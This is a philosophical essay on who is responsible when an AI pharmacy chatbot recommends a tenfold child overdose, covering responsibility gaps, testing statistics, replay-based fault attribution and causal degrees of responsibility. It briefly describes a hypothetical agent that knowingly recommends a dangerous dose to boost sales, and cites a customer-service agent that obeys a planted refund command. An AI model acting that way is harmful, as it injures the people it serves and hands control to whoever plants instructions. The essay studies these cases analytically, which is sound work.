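If Frankfurt and Watson are right, it doesn't matter how a builder gives an agent the capacities that responsibility requires. The chatbot's responsibility would then depend entirely on questions such as whether it responds to reasons. A problem for this view is that it implies Beth is responsible for what she does after the brainwashing. If she misses her sister's wedding the week after to finish a paper, it seems harsh to blame her.

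Fischer wants to avoid this result without excusing Ernie. He requires the mechanism behind an act to be the agent's own, which depends on its history. In Pereboom's Case 1, the neuroscientists interfere with a mechanism Plum already has, so Fischer doesn't hold him responsible. In Case 2, they gave Plum his way of reasoning at the start, and he has never had another. Fischer sees no reason to deny that it is his, and he says the same about Ernie. On this view, an agent could be responsible for acting on any values its builder installed at the beginning, but not if the builder overrode those values after the agent had made them its own.

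This would restrict current practice, since developers often train a model in several stages and adjust it again after release. Whether a later stage resembles Beth's brainwashing depends on whether the earlier version already had values of its own. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) sets a stricter condition for free agency, because she thinks a digital agent develops its character freely only if the changes come from within and fit its core values and dispositions. If a system were capable of this, she would count much of today's training and filtering as coercion and manipulation. A developer who followed her condition would have to let the system modify itself, and few pharmacies would want that in a product that advises parents about doses.

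Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias instead look for a relevant difference between Ernie and ordinary people. They propose that people are responsible for an act only if they are its causal source, meaning the factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to the act. When someone decides to go home, the causal source is usually their own decision, because they would have stayed if they had decided to, and would still have gone home if many other things had been different. The causal source of Ernie's act is Diana's choice, so on this view he is not responsible for it.

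Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that this excuses too many people. Suppose a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole could turn out to be the causal source, but surely the driver is still to blame. Gudmunsen responds in his thesis with a narrower excuse. Under his condition, Agentless Sources, someone is not responsible for an act if *another agent's* action was its causal source, so potholes, genes and luck don't excuse anyone. He accepts the odd consequence that Beth would meet his condition if an electrical field had happened to give her the same new values.

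This reply demands the most of a builder. Gudmunsen argues that good intentions are not enough, because a designer who wants an agent to be autonomous still chooses the parts that limit what it can do. Choosing the agent's desires at random from a list wouldn't work either, since the designer wrote the list. For the same reason, the random numbers developers use in training probably wouldn't satisfy him. He recommends letting artificial agents evolve, so that the source of their actions is closer to natural selection. In the thesis he concludes that every existing artificial system fails the condition, including machine learning systems. He therefore agrees with Hakli and Mäkelä about present machines but disagrees with them about what is possible.

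### How well a trained model fits the cases

Diana chooses Ernie's zygote because she knows which act it will lead to. A developer has much less control. As Sekatskaya explains, engineers write the algorithms that govern training, but they don't write the model's concepts and rules. Those come from gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the model's errors. Nobody at the developer wrote a rule about painkillers. Perhaps the training data included leaflets with a misplaced decimal point, and nobody there read them.

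Design matters for Gudmunsen's condition because he bases his verdict on how reliably designers get what they want. He says that if conditions were different, they would change the design to achieve the same purpose. Someone designing a golf ball for the moon, for example, would choose a material with more mass. This reliability explains why the chatbot's answers are usually helpful, but it explains the overdose poorly. Diana would have rearranged the atoms to ensure Ernie's act, whereas a developer that noticed the wrong dose would presumably have changed the training to remove it. Gudmunsen thinks that a designer's intentions don't matter and that an accidental intervention can undermine autonomy too. But an accident is seldom connected to its result reliably enough to be a causal source.

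Surprisingly, Gudmunsen's condition may excuse the chatbot in the systematic version of the pharmacy case but not in the rare one. In the rare version, the draw is the factor most closely connected with the overdose, since almost any other draw would have given 5 millilitres. A draw is not an agent, so the condition gives the chatbot no excuse. In the systematic version, the overdose still occurs with most seeds, so its source must lie elsewhere. If investigators deleted one line of the chain's hidden instructions and the failure rate fell from 93% to 0.02%, the chain's decision to include that line would be a plausible causal source, and the chatbot would have an excuse.

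So the condition could excuse the chatbot for the systematic overdose but not for the rare one. List's test of causal control suggested the opposite, because it made the systematic overdose look more like the chatbot's own act. The condition and the test don't strictly conflict, since an agent that lacks one excuse may have another, and the rare overdose may still be outside the chatbot's control even though no designer caused it. But it would be strange to blame the chatbot more for an unlucky draw than for an error it makes nearly every time, which suggests that the causal source is at most part of what matters.

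### Does exact replay make a developer more like Diana?

If all five inputs are fixed, the overdose follows from them as surely as Ernie's act follows from the state of his universe. But Diana does her calculation before she makes the zygote, and she acts on the result. The developer couldn't do the same, because it had neither the parent's question nor the seed when it set the weights. It might still have known that such errors were likely, but that foresight doesn't depend on whether anyone can reproduce this particular answer.

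Exact replay doesn't change the chatbot's history either. If the chain had kept no log, the chatbot would still have had the same makers and training, so being designed would excuse it just as much or as little.

Someone could, however, use reproducibility to act much more like Diana. Suppose the chain's website has a button that always sends the same question about painkillers, and the chain runs the chatbot so that its answers are exactly repeatable. A malicious employee tries seeds until one produces the overdose, which in the rare version takes about 5,000 attempts on average. She then sets the server to use that seed every time. Like Diana, she has chosen a starting state for what it will lead to. Without reliable reproduction, her plan might fail, because the answer could change between her test and the parent's click.

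She is obviously to blame, and the low failure rate is no defence. Now suppose that another employee fixes the same seed for an innocent reason, such as making the website easier to test, and never runs this question. The chatbot, the seed and the overdose are the same. The philosopher Robyn Repko Waller would say that the chatbot's responsibility could still differ, because she thinks you can deserve less blame for an act if another agent intended you to do it. Fischer and Gudmunsen reject this, as they don't see how a designer's private aims could affect the responsibility of the agent it created if everything else is equal. If they are right, the employee's intention greatly affects how much she is to blame but doesn't change the chatbot's responsibility.

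### Blame for the system and blame for its makers

Whether design removes a system's responsibility is a separate question from whether it increases the designer's. Blame is not a fixed amount that the two must divide, so excusing a chatbot does not automatically add to its developer's share. Mele thinks the electrical field would undermine Beth's autonomy just as the brainwashers did, even though there would be nobody else to blame. Someone who holds Ernie responsible can also blame Diana for what she set in motion.

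Deery and Nahmias allow an agent to share responsibility when two causes have equally strong connections with an act, but they think this seldom happens. It is rare on their theory because they look for the strongest cause of a single act. A developer can also be blameworthy for its own acts, such as training a model carelessly or ignoring a bad test result, whatever the strongest cause of the chatbot's answer was. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argued that the designer of an artificial agent would have strong moral responsibility even if the agent could learn, have intentions of a kind and fully modify its own rules, and met a published set of conditions for moral agency.

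In the rare version of the pharmacy case, it's possible that neither the chatbot nor its makers are responsible. If Keshet is right that today's language models don't recognise reasons at all, the chatbot is blameless, whoever designed it. If the developer and the chain ran the same question 1,000 times before the launch, they had about an 82% chance of seeing no overdose. If they saw none, tested many other questions just as thoroughly and told parents to check the label, they may have taken all reasonable care. The child's injury would then fall into a responsibility gap. In the systematic version, the same 1,000 runs would have produced about 930 overdoses. The chatbot would be no more responsible than before, but a company that launched it anyway would deserve severe blame.

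For both to be responsible, the system would have to be more capable. Imagine a future pharmacy agent with every capacity that Hakli and Mäkelä grant their robot. Its developer trained it to sell as much medicine as possible, saw during testing that it sometimes recommended dangerous amounts, and released it anyway. The agent knows the child's weight and understands what the medicine could do to her, but it recommends 50 millilitres so that the parent will buy another bottle. If Frankfurt and Watson are right about Ernie, the agent is to blame for that recommendation even though the developer gave it its desire to sell. The developer is to blame for training the agent this way and for releasing it, and the agent's knowledge of the danger doesn't reduce that blame.

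## Does the ability to replay make a harm foreseeable?

In the rare version of the pharmacy case, the companies' best defence is that nobody at the chain or the developer knew this parent's question would lead to an overdose. Exact replay seems to weaken this defence, because anyone who had run the same question with the same seed beforehand would have seen the answer. Yet some philosophers have argued for twenty years that the makers of learning machines can't know what their machines will do.

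### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias begins with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, because she knew what to expect. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Learning machines don't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. Because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, its manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the delay. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer. He defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

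Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about future weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps to avenge other robots. Its programmers are to blame if they were negligent. Otherwise, Sparrow argues, the weapon's autonomy means they aren't responsible for the bombing, much as parents aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft didn't control its choice of target, and punishing a machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

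The pharmacy chatbot differs from both machines. Matthias relies heavily on the lift's continued learning while it is in use, but the chatbot's weights stay the same from one parent to the next. A pharmacy agent that stored notes between conversations would be more like the lift. His other reason does apply to the chatbot. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its makers have to test it to find out.

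Sparrow's argument requires more than unpredictability. He says that randomness alone doesn't make a system autonomous, and he compares weapons that occasionally go astray to long-range artillery, where whoever decides to fire accepts the risk. A chatbot that gives a wrong dose because of an unlucky random draw is much more like a stray shell than an aircraft that takes revenge. So on Sparrow's account, the chain may be responsible for the rare overdose.

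### How many answers would someone have to check?

The child's family might argue that the companies can't plead ignorance because they could have known the overdose would happen. It followed from five inputs, and the companies had a computer that could work out the result in seconds.

The trouble is that the companies had the computer but not the parent's question or the seed, so testers would have had to guess both. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible questions of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so it is fairer to count only sensible questions about children's medicines. Suppose parents ask about 20 medicines for children of 26 different weights, with 50 combinations of symptoms, 10 histories of earlier doses and 10,000 ways of wording the question:

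> 20 × 26 × 50 × 10 × 10,000 = 2.6 billion questions

A seed stored as a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so each question has that many possible runs. Across all the questions, that makes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ runs. At 1,000 answers a second, running them all would take about 350 million years, even without repeating them for different batch sizes.

### Is there a quicker way to find out?

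Testers could run the model less often if they had an easier way to work out its answers. Astronomers, for example, can predict a gas planet's orbit from Kepler's laws without tracking its molecules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that many processes allow no such shortcut, a property he calls computational irreducibility. He thinks this is why people seem to have free will even if definite laws govern their brains. Selmer Bringsjord replied that people can seem to have free will without having it.

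Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, try to move from apparent freedom to something closer to actual freedom. They imagine John, a cook who knows thousands of breakfasts and sometimes makes a Canadian omelette in memory of his late wife. Scientists scan his apartment one evening and lock a computer in a safe to simulate what he will do. The simulation gets his breakfast right, but it may finish before he starts cooking or long afterwards. Krumm and Müller argue that the timing can't affect whether he was free, but that it matters whether the computer had to reproduce his thoughts about his wife to get the right answer. If it did, the prediction contained another copy of John, and he can still be the source of his choice.

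Krumm and Müller say a process has computational sourcehood if other computers can typically reproduce its outputs only by simulating it almost exactly, step by step, however long they take. They conjecture that most programs have this property, but they haven't proved it. The universal computers described in textbooks simulate other programs step by step, but it is much harder to show that every possible universal computer must do so in most cases.

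Exact replay fits this picture, since it reproduces the overdose by repeating the model's calculation. If there is no other way to get the answer, saying that the developer could have foreseen the overdose means little more than saying that the developer could have produced it. But the conjecture is about most programs, and there might still be a shortcut for predicting a particular language model's output. Sourcehood wouldn't make the chatbot responsible either, because very simple programs might have it too. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), which builds on the idea, denies that AI systems have genuine agency.

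Even without a shortcut to individual answers, testers can make rougher predictions, like those that Kepler's laws make possible. They can estimate how often the chatbot recommends an overdose without knowing which parents will get that advice.

### A God who knows every answer in advance

Christian theologians have long asked how people can be responsible for what they do if God made them and knew they would do it. In *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, published in National Catholic Reporter, the philosopher David Danks and the computer scientist Mike Kirby apply medieval answers to a self-driving taxi. In the medieval view they describe, people use intellect to work out what they could reasonably do and will to choose among the possibilities. Someone might use intellect to decide to take an umbrella, and will to pick the red one. Danks and Kirby compare the taxi's intellect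 to what its developers built into it. If the developers spelled out how the taxi should behave at crosswalks, Danks and Kirby hold them responsible for what it does there. But if the taxi does something unexpected at an oddly painted crosswalk, they attribute that mainly to its "will" and hold the taxi responsible.

In the pharmacy chatbot, the model makes both "5" and "50" possible and the draw picks one, but it would be odd to call a draw a will. Making responsibility depend on what the developers expected is also a problem. The less they tested the taxi, the more of its behaviour would be unexpected, so they could shift responsibility onto the taxi by being careless.

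Followers of the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina offer a closer parallel. They hold that God knows what any possible person would freely do in any situation, and that he knows this independently of his decision about what to create. Rusavuk calls this middle knowledge in *Molinism's kryptonite*. Climenhaga and Rubio (2022) explain that such a God can direct everything that happens without taking risks, by putting people in situations where he knows what they will do. They argue that humans would then lack free will, even though God doesn't cause their choices.

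There are similar truths about the chatbot, because a finished model on a given set-up has one answer for each pairing of question and seed. We can imagine a huge table of these answers. Molina's God knows the equivalent table for people before he creates anyone, but the developer has to build the model first and can then read only one row at a time, by running it. If a company knew the whole table and still let this question run with this seed, it would have chosen the overdose, much as the goddess Diana chose what Ernie would do. A company that has read a few thousand rows has only taken a risk, which might or might not have been reasonable.

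Rusavuk points out that even Molina's God needs luck, because he doesn't control what free people would do and might not have liked what he found. Developers depend less on luck, because if they find a bad output, they can retrain the model and get a different set of outputs.

### What should the companies have checked?

What people should check depends on how likely a fault is, how much harm it could do and how hard it is to check. A pharmacist could open every sealed box of tablets and count the contents, but nobody would blame her for missing a box with too few tablets just because she could have found it. If several boxes from the same batch had already been short, she should have opened more of them.

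The chain had good reason to check doses, since tenfold errors are a known hazard and a question about a feverish child is one of the first that a pharmacy should expect. Suppose the testers ran the parent's exact question 1,000 times with fresh seeds. The chance of seeing at least one overdose in n runs is:

> 1 − (1 − failure rate)ⁿ

In the rare version, the chance of at least one overdose in 1,000 tests is 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%, so the testers would most likely see only good answers and approve the chatbot. If parents then held five million such conversations, about 1,000 of the answers would contain an overdose. At the pace of its first week, Loblaw's chatbot would answer five million questions of all kinds in less than a year.

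The testers' 1,000 good answers were also a weak test for a chain that expects millions of questions, though they might be enough for one small pharmacy. After n runs without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 1,000 runs, that limit is 0.3%, which still allows for up to about 15,000 overdoses in five million conversations.

A 95% chance of catching the rare fault would require about 15,000 runs, which would take 25 minutes at ten answers a second. Testing all 20 medicines at all 26 weights this way would take about nine days. A pharmacist who spent a minute on each answer would need 250 hours for the first question alone, but a program could compare each dose with the maximum for the child's weight. This seems a reasonable amount of work to avoid poisoning children.

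The chain could also have checked the actual answer before the parent saw it. Once the parent clicked, the chain's system had all five inputs and the model was computing the answer anyway, so a simple program could have held back any dose above the safe limit. This would work even if there is no shortcut to the model's output, because the program only has to read the output once it exists. The family therefore has a good point, but it has little to do with replay, since the same check would be possible for a chatbot whose answers nobody could ever reproduce.

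### Foreseeing the kind of harm

If the companies had known the failure rate in the rare version, they could have forecast that five million conversations would very probably lead to between 940 and 1,060 overdoses, but they couldn't have identified any of the families in advance.

Matthias doubts that such forecasts help. He mentions in a footnote that 97% of lifts might operate within 1% of their best performance, but says this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't answer the question of responsibility. He is right that we can't tell from a failure rate who is to blame for one answer. But the companies decided to launch a chatbot, not to give that answer, and the failure rate was the information they needed for that decision.

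*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) applies similar reasoning to civilian AI systems that armies could adapt for war. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about what will probably happen. The paper argues that developers likewise bear some responsibility for uses they can reasonably foresee, even unwanted ones. Taking steps to make those uses less likely may relieve them of that responsibility.

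A sensible test of whether a harm was foreseeable is whether the companies could have predicted it in enough detail to know what precaution to take. "Something might go wrong" is too vague, since it is true of every product. But if the law or morality required a prediction as specific as "This parent will get ten times the safe dose on Tuesday", almost nobody could ever be blamed for carelessness. "The chatbot will sometimes recommend a dangerously high dose for a child" is specific enough, because it shows that the chatbot needs a dose limit. The companies could have predicted that without running the model.

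A more unusual failure might not be foreseeable. Suppose the chatbot gave safe doses in every test but recommended too much whenever the parent mentioned a pet tortoise. A dose limit would still catch that error. But if the advice was dangerous in a way that no pharmacist had thought of, the companies could truthfully say they had foreseen neither that particular error nor that kind of error.

### After the first replay

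Suppose the parent complains and sends a screenshot. The chain might wonder whether the parent misread the answer or edited the picture. If investigators replay the logged run and get the same answer, the chain then knows that its chatbot can tell a parent to give a child ten times the safe dose.

Investigators don't yet know how often this happens, but they can find out quickly by rerunning the question with fresh seeds. At 100,000 such questions a week, a rare error would produce about three overdoses a day in the meantime, and a systematic one about 13,000. Until they know the rate, the safest course is to stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses.

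Fixing only what the replay showed would achieve almost nothing. In the rare version, about 859,000 of the 4.3 billion seeds give the overdose for this one question, and blocking the seed in the log removes only one of them. Blocking the parent's exact wording is not much better, since the next parent will probably word the question differently. The chain now knows that this kind of failure can happen, so it has to protect parents from other failures of the same kind as well.

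If the chain leaves the chatbot unchanged, the chain can't rely on the responsibility gap for the next overdose. Sparrow says that when the makers of a weapon have told buyers that it may attack the wrong targets, those who deploy it anyway take on the responsibility. After a replay, the chain is in much the same position as those buyers. The developer may not be, if nobody has told it about the fault. The chain should therefore also report the fault to the developer, especially since other companies may be using the same model. A developer that hears about the fault and hides it from its other customers can't rely on the responsibility gap either. Even Matthias allows that the maker of an adaptive lift might be responsible for selling it without properly warning of the dangers.

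A company that can't replay the answer still can't use ignorance as an excuse, because a complaint about an overdose is reason enough to rerun the prompt with new random seeds.

The chain doesn't always have to withdraw the chatbot once it knows about the fault. At two overdoses in 10,000 answers, the chatbot might still be safer than whatever parents would otherwise find in the middle of the night. That could justify keeping it in service, but it would hardly justify leaving out a dose limit, which costs almost nothing.

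### Replies to the gap

One way to close the gap is to blame whoever started the machine. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. If the factory builds the car as planned, that person is responsible for it. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio admits that holding the person fully responsible for the altered car "may be too much", since they could neither foresee nor control what happened. But he denies that the robots decided anything, because the factory, once started, must run until it finishes or fails, whereas a person whose alarm clock rings can choose to stay in bed.

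He also considers a program that refuses commands at random. He thinks it still only carries out its programmer's plan. The same would presumably apply to a chatbot that draws its tokens at random. He objects to Sparrow's comparison with parents because children grow up and leave, while an AI system never fully leaves its users' care, since every operation needs their input. He thinks this narrows the gap but does not close it.

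Even that may be too strong. In the pharmacy case, the parent pressed the button by asking the chatbot a question. The chatbot would have said nothing otherwise, but the parent is the last person we should blame. To explain why, we have to say that the parent had no reason to expect an overdose and the pharmacy chain did. That explanation depends on what each of them could foresee, which is the question the start button was supposed to help us avoid.

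Animals can act by themselves to some extent, yet people can be responsible for what happens when they use animals as instruments. Köhler (2020) argues in *Instrumental Robots* that the same explanation of responsibility works for AI systems that act under supervision. This is a reason to consider whether the chain is responsible, since it used the chatbot to advise its customers. Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap can still reply that using an instrument doesn't make a person blameworthy for everything it does. If a well-trained guide dog bites a stranger for the first time, its owner may have done nothing wrong.

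Other replies concern the decision to accept a risk. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could agree in advance to take responsibility for an unpredictable machine, in exchange for the prestige of high office. The chain could appoint a chief pharmacist on these terms, who would then have to explain to the family what happened, apologise and perhaps resign. That makes the chief pharmacist answerable, but nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing to take responsibility.

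Zoë Porter's *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021) uses a similar distinction. She describes a care-home robot that helps residents stand up and adapts to their preferences. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Nobody foresaw this combination. Porter argues that the injury is still attributable to the people who delegated the task to the robot, both those who used it in the home and those who designed and approved it. They are also blameworthy if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the robot didn't justify the risk to residents.

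Her second condition is useful in the pharmacy case. Suppose the chain tested the chatbot thoroughly but launched it only to avoid paying for a telephone line that gave better advice. The chain might then deserve blame even for the rare overdose. But if the chatbot gave good advice to parents who would otherwise have had none, the same risk could be justified.

Sparrow objects that all such replies risk punishing people for events they didn't control. He accepts the artillery comparison only for weapons that sometimes miss. If a machine really chooses its own targets, he thinks the officer's acceptance of a general risk no longer makes the officer responsible for its choices. He may be right about such machines, but his argument helps the pharmacy chain only if its chatbot makes choices in the same sense. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) denies that any medical AI now on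 the horizon is a moral agent or anything close to one. It finds no responsibility gap in medical AI and holds designers responsible for how their systems perform.

Careless testing doesn't refute the responsibility gap either, since Matthias and Sparrow both have in mind makers who did their work properly, but it does make the gap smaller. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that because developers often can't predict what an AI system will decide, they have to think even more carefully than other designers about what might go wrong. On this view, a developer that says "nobody could have known what it would do" has given a reason for more tests and a dose limit, and should be able to show that it provided them.

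But no amount of testing brings the risk to zero. After 15,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.02%, or 1,000 overdoses in five million conversations. If the companies ran all those tests, added a dose limit that failed for some obscure reason, warned parents and had a good purpose, and a child is injured anyway, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias says much the same about ordinary accidents, such as a remote-controlled vehicle falling into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a slow radio link. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. This seems to leave a gap in responsibility only if we expect every injury to be someone's fault.

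## What can a replay show about who was at fault?

An exact replay of the overdose looks the same whether or not the companies took reasonable care. Investigators learn more if they change one thing and run the model again. If the overdose disappears when they correct a line that the pharmacy chain wrote, that line made a difference. But reruns alone can't show whether the chain was at fault for it.

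### Changing one thing at a time

Investigators should first check that their replay matches the answer the parent received, because replays can agree with one another and still differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 moments from simulated tasks in which a fixed script replaced the language model and tools sometimes failed at random. Five restored copies of each moment always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved files lacked the random number generator's position. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 cases matched the original run.

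Now suppose the replay does match, and that in the systematic version the chain's hidden instructions give the strength of its own-brand paracetamol syrup with a misplaced decimal point, as 2.4 milligrams per millilitre instead of 24. A dose of 120 milligrams is 5 millilitres of the real syrup but 50 millilitres according to that line. Investigators change one factor at a time and do 10,000 fresh-seed reruns for each change. These results are invented:

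| Change | Overdoses in 10,000 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 9,300 |
| Reword the parent's question | 9,280 |
| Correct the strength of the syrup | 2 |
| Use the developer's next model version | 410 |

The parent's wording made almost no difference. Correcting the strength removed nearly all the overdoses, but so did using the newer model, which usually detects that no pharmacy sells such a weak syrup. The developer and the chain can therefore each blame the other, the developer by citing the third row and the chain by citing the fourth.

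The fourth row is harder to interpret because a new model version changes many factors at once. Even small edits to a model have side effects. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) studied a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris and worked out what the edited model would have written instead. Only 54.6% of the new sentences named Rome, and many had changed in unrelated ways. So the fourth row is evidence that a safer model was possible, but it doesn't show what made the model safer or whether the developer could have built it in time.

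In the rare version, nearly every change seems to prevent the overdose. If investigators delete a remark about opening hours and rerun the question once with a new seed, the overdose will almost certainly disappear, as it would have if they had deleted nothing. They need to compare the result with reruns in which nothing is changed, as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes such a comparison in a test of how well AI models can repair the mistakes of other AI agents, which did back-office work for a simulated online shop. The researchers restored a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replaced that one action and let the agent continue five times. They then did the same with the original action left in place, and counted only the difference in success rates. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3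 percentage points, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule, treating a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. If the later steps draw new random numbers, almost any step before a rare failure would count as responsible. Canale and Soulis also warn that a repair can work without addressing the original cause. For example, an instruction never to recommend more than 10 millilitres might prevent the overdose regardless of what caused it.

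Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone who reads the record of an agent's actions and picks out the step that looks wrong can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened along the way. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a planted command to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and then issues the refund. Issuing the refund does the damage, but the agent made the decision earlier. AI models that try to name the faulty step by reading such records do badly, with a best accuracy of about 14% on one set of tests.

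Shah instead makes the agent repeat its decision at each step many times and measures how often the bad result recurs. But a new decision at an early step also changes everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference, after which the agent is committed to the bad result.

### When two safeguards were missing

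Lawyers and philosophers often begin by looking for but-for causes, which are factors without which the harm would not have happened. Rerunning the system with one factor changed tests for these directly, but the test can fail when two things went wrong at once.

Suppose the model produced the overdose, and two safeguards together could have stopped it. The chain could have installed a checker that flags dangerous doses, and the developer could have supplied a function that holds back flagged answers. Neither did. If investigators add only the checker to the replay, the answer is flagged but still goes out, and if they add only the hold function, the answer goes out because nothing has flagged it. Each company can truthfully say that its omission made no difference.

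The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, that deals with such cases. It describes the situation with variables and equations. Here, 1 means that a safeguard is present and 0 that it is missing:

> the overdose reaches the parent if checker = 0 or hold = 0

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use an early version of the definition. Roughly, a fact is a cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

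1. The fact and the harm both occurred.
2. We can change some other facts so that the harm depends on this one. Those changes must not prevent the harm by themselves.
3. The proposed cause contains nothing unnecessary.

To test whether the missing checker was a cause, we imagine that the hold function was present. The overdose still reaches the parent because nothing flags it, but adding the checker would now stop it. So the missing checker is a cause, and by the same reasoning, so is the missing hold function.

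Chockler and Halpern then define a degree of responsibility:

> degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts we have to change before the harm depends on the one we are testing. For each missing safeguard k is 1, so each scores 1/2. If either safeguard could have stopped the overdose alone, k would be 0 and both would score 1. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the winner's six voters scores 1.

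Two companies can both score 1, so these scores aren't shares of a fixed total. Shah does divide responsibility into shares, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference each factor makes across all combinations of the others. In a simulated failure that required two wrong steps, this method assigned the steps 0.44 and 0.45. It would assign half to each of our two missing safeguards whether both were needed to prevent the injury or either would have been enough, so it doesn't distinguish a company that could have prevented the injury alone from one that needed the other's help. That difference seems worth keeping when judging fault.

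The answer also depends on the definition of causation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) proposes a stricter definition, which lets us hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. Under that definition, the two omissions together caused the overdose, and each was only part of the cause. According to the paper, there is no convincing way to prove one definition right.

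According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. But this measure can't separate the companies from the parent, whose question was also necessary for the overdose and so also scores 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal, because people more readily call something a cause if it is unusual. It is normal for a parent to ask a pharmacy about a dose, but it isn't normal, or at least shouldn't be, for a pharmacy to give out doses without checking them.

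### What the companies believed

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, adds a condition about belief. On his account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and at least one of these was true of some alternative action:

- The agent believed the alternative would make the outcome less likely.
- The agent believed the alternative would leave the outcome equally likely but make the agent less likely to be its cause.

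The chain meets the first of these if it believed that a checker would reduce the risk. If it knew that the developer had no hold function, it would have expected a checker to leave the risk unchanged, but it still meets the second, because with a checker in place its omission would no longer have been among the causes. Beckers wants this result because of cases like a ten-member firing squad in which each member knows that the prisoner will die even without their shot. If only the likelihood of the death counted, none of them would be responsible for it.

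That reasoning is less persuasive for the chain, which would have been buying an alarm that nobody would answer. But the chain could have done better by delaying the launch until the developer supplied the hold function. It presumably knew this would make an overdose less likely, so it is responsible by the first test too.

One of Beckers's examples shows why he ranks the two tests in that order. An assassin believes there is a 60% chance that someone else's switch will set off a bomb. He turns on a second switch, which guarantees the explosion. Because of the wiring, this lowers the chance that his own choice will be a cause from 60% to 40%. Beckers still holds him responsible because he knowingly made the explosion more likely. Similarly, a company can't escape responsibility by arranging its contracts so that any failure will probably trace back to a supplier, if the arrangement makes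 failures more common.

A more serious difficulty is that Beckers relies on what the agent actually believed. A chain that never tested its chatbot might sincerely have thought that it made no mistakes. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If we judge him by what he believed, he isn't to blame for the patient's death. But the danger is well documented, so a lawyer could argue that the court should judge him by what he ought to have known. Replay can help to establish what a company would have learned by testing its chatbot, but it can't settle whether to judge the company by that or by what it actually believed.

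### "Same seed, different input" has no single meaning

The parent wants to know whether *her* child would have been safe if the chain had written better instructions, and she may not care about 10,000 reruns. It seems investigators could answer her question by keeping the original seed and changing only the instructions.

A shift in the draws made the remark about the blue bottle seem to matter. Because of such shifts, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) warn in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that reusing the seed is not enough. Investigators can solve this by recording the generator's state at every token, but a deeper problem remains even when every draw lines up.

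Suppose token A is the overdose and token B is the safe dose. With the original instructions, A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. The draw is 0.55. The corrected instructions move both probabilities to 0.5. The result depends on which token the decoder puts first on the line from 0 to 1:

| Order on the line | Original instructions | Corrected instructions | Result for a draw of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
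| A, then B | A from 0 to 0.6 | A from 0 to 0.5 | A becomes B |
| B, then A | A from 0.4 to 1 | A from 0.5 to 1 | A stays A |

The correction would have saved the child if A came first, but would have made no difference to her if B came first. The two rows have the same model, probabilities and draw, and differ only in the order of the tokens, which is an arbitrary feature of the software.

The order affects which families the correction would have helped, but not how many overdoses it would prevent. In 100 runs with evenly spread draws, the original instructions lead to about 60 overdoses, and the correction prevents about 10 of them. These are the runs with draws between 0.5 and 0.6 if A comes first, or between 0.4 and 0.5 if B comes first.

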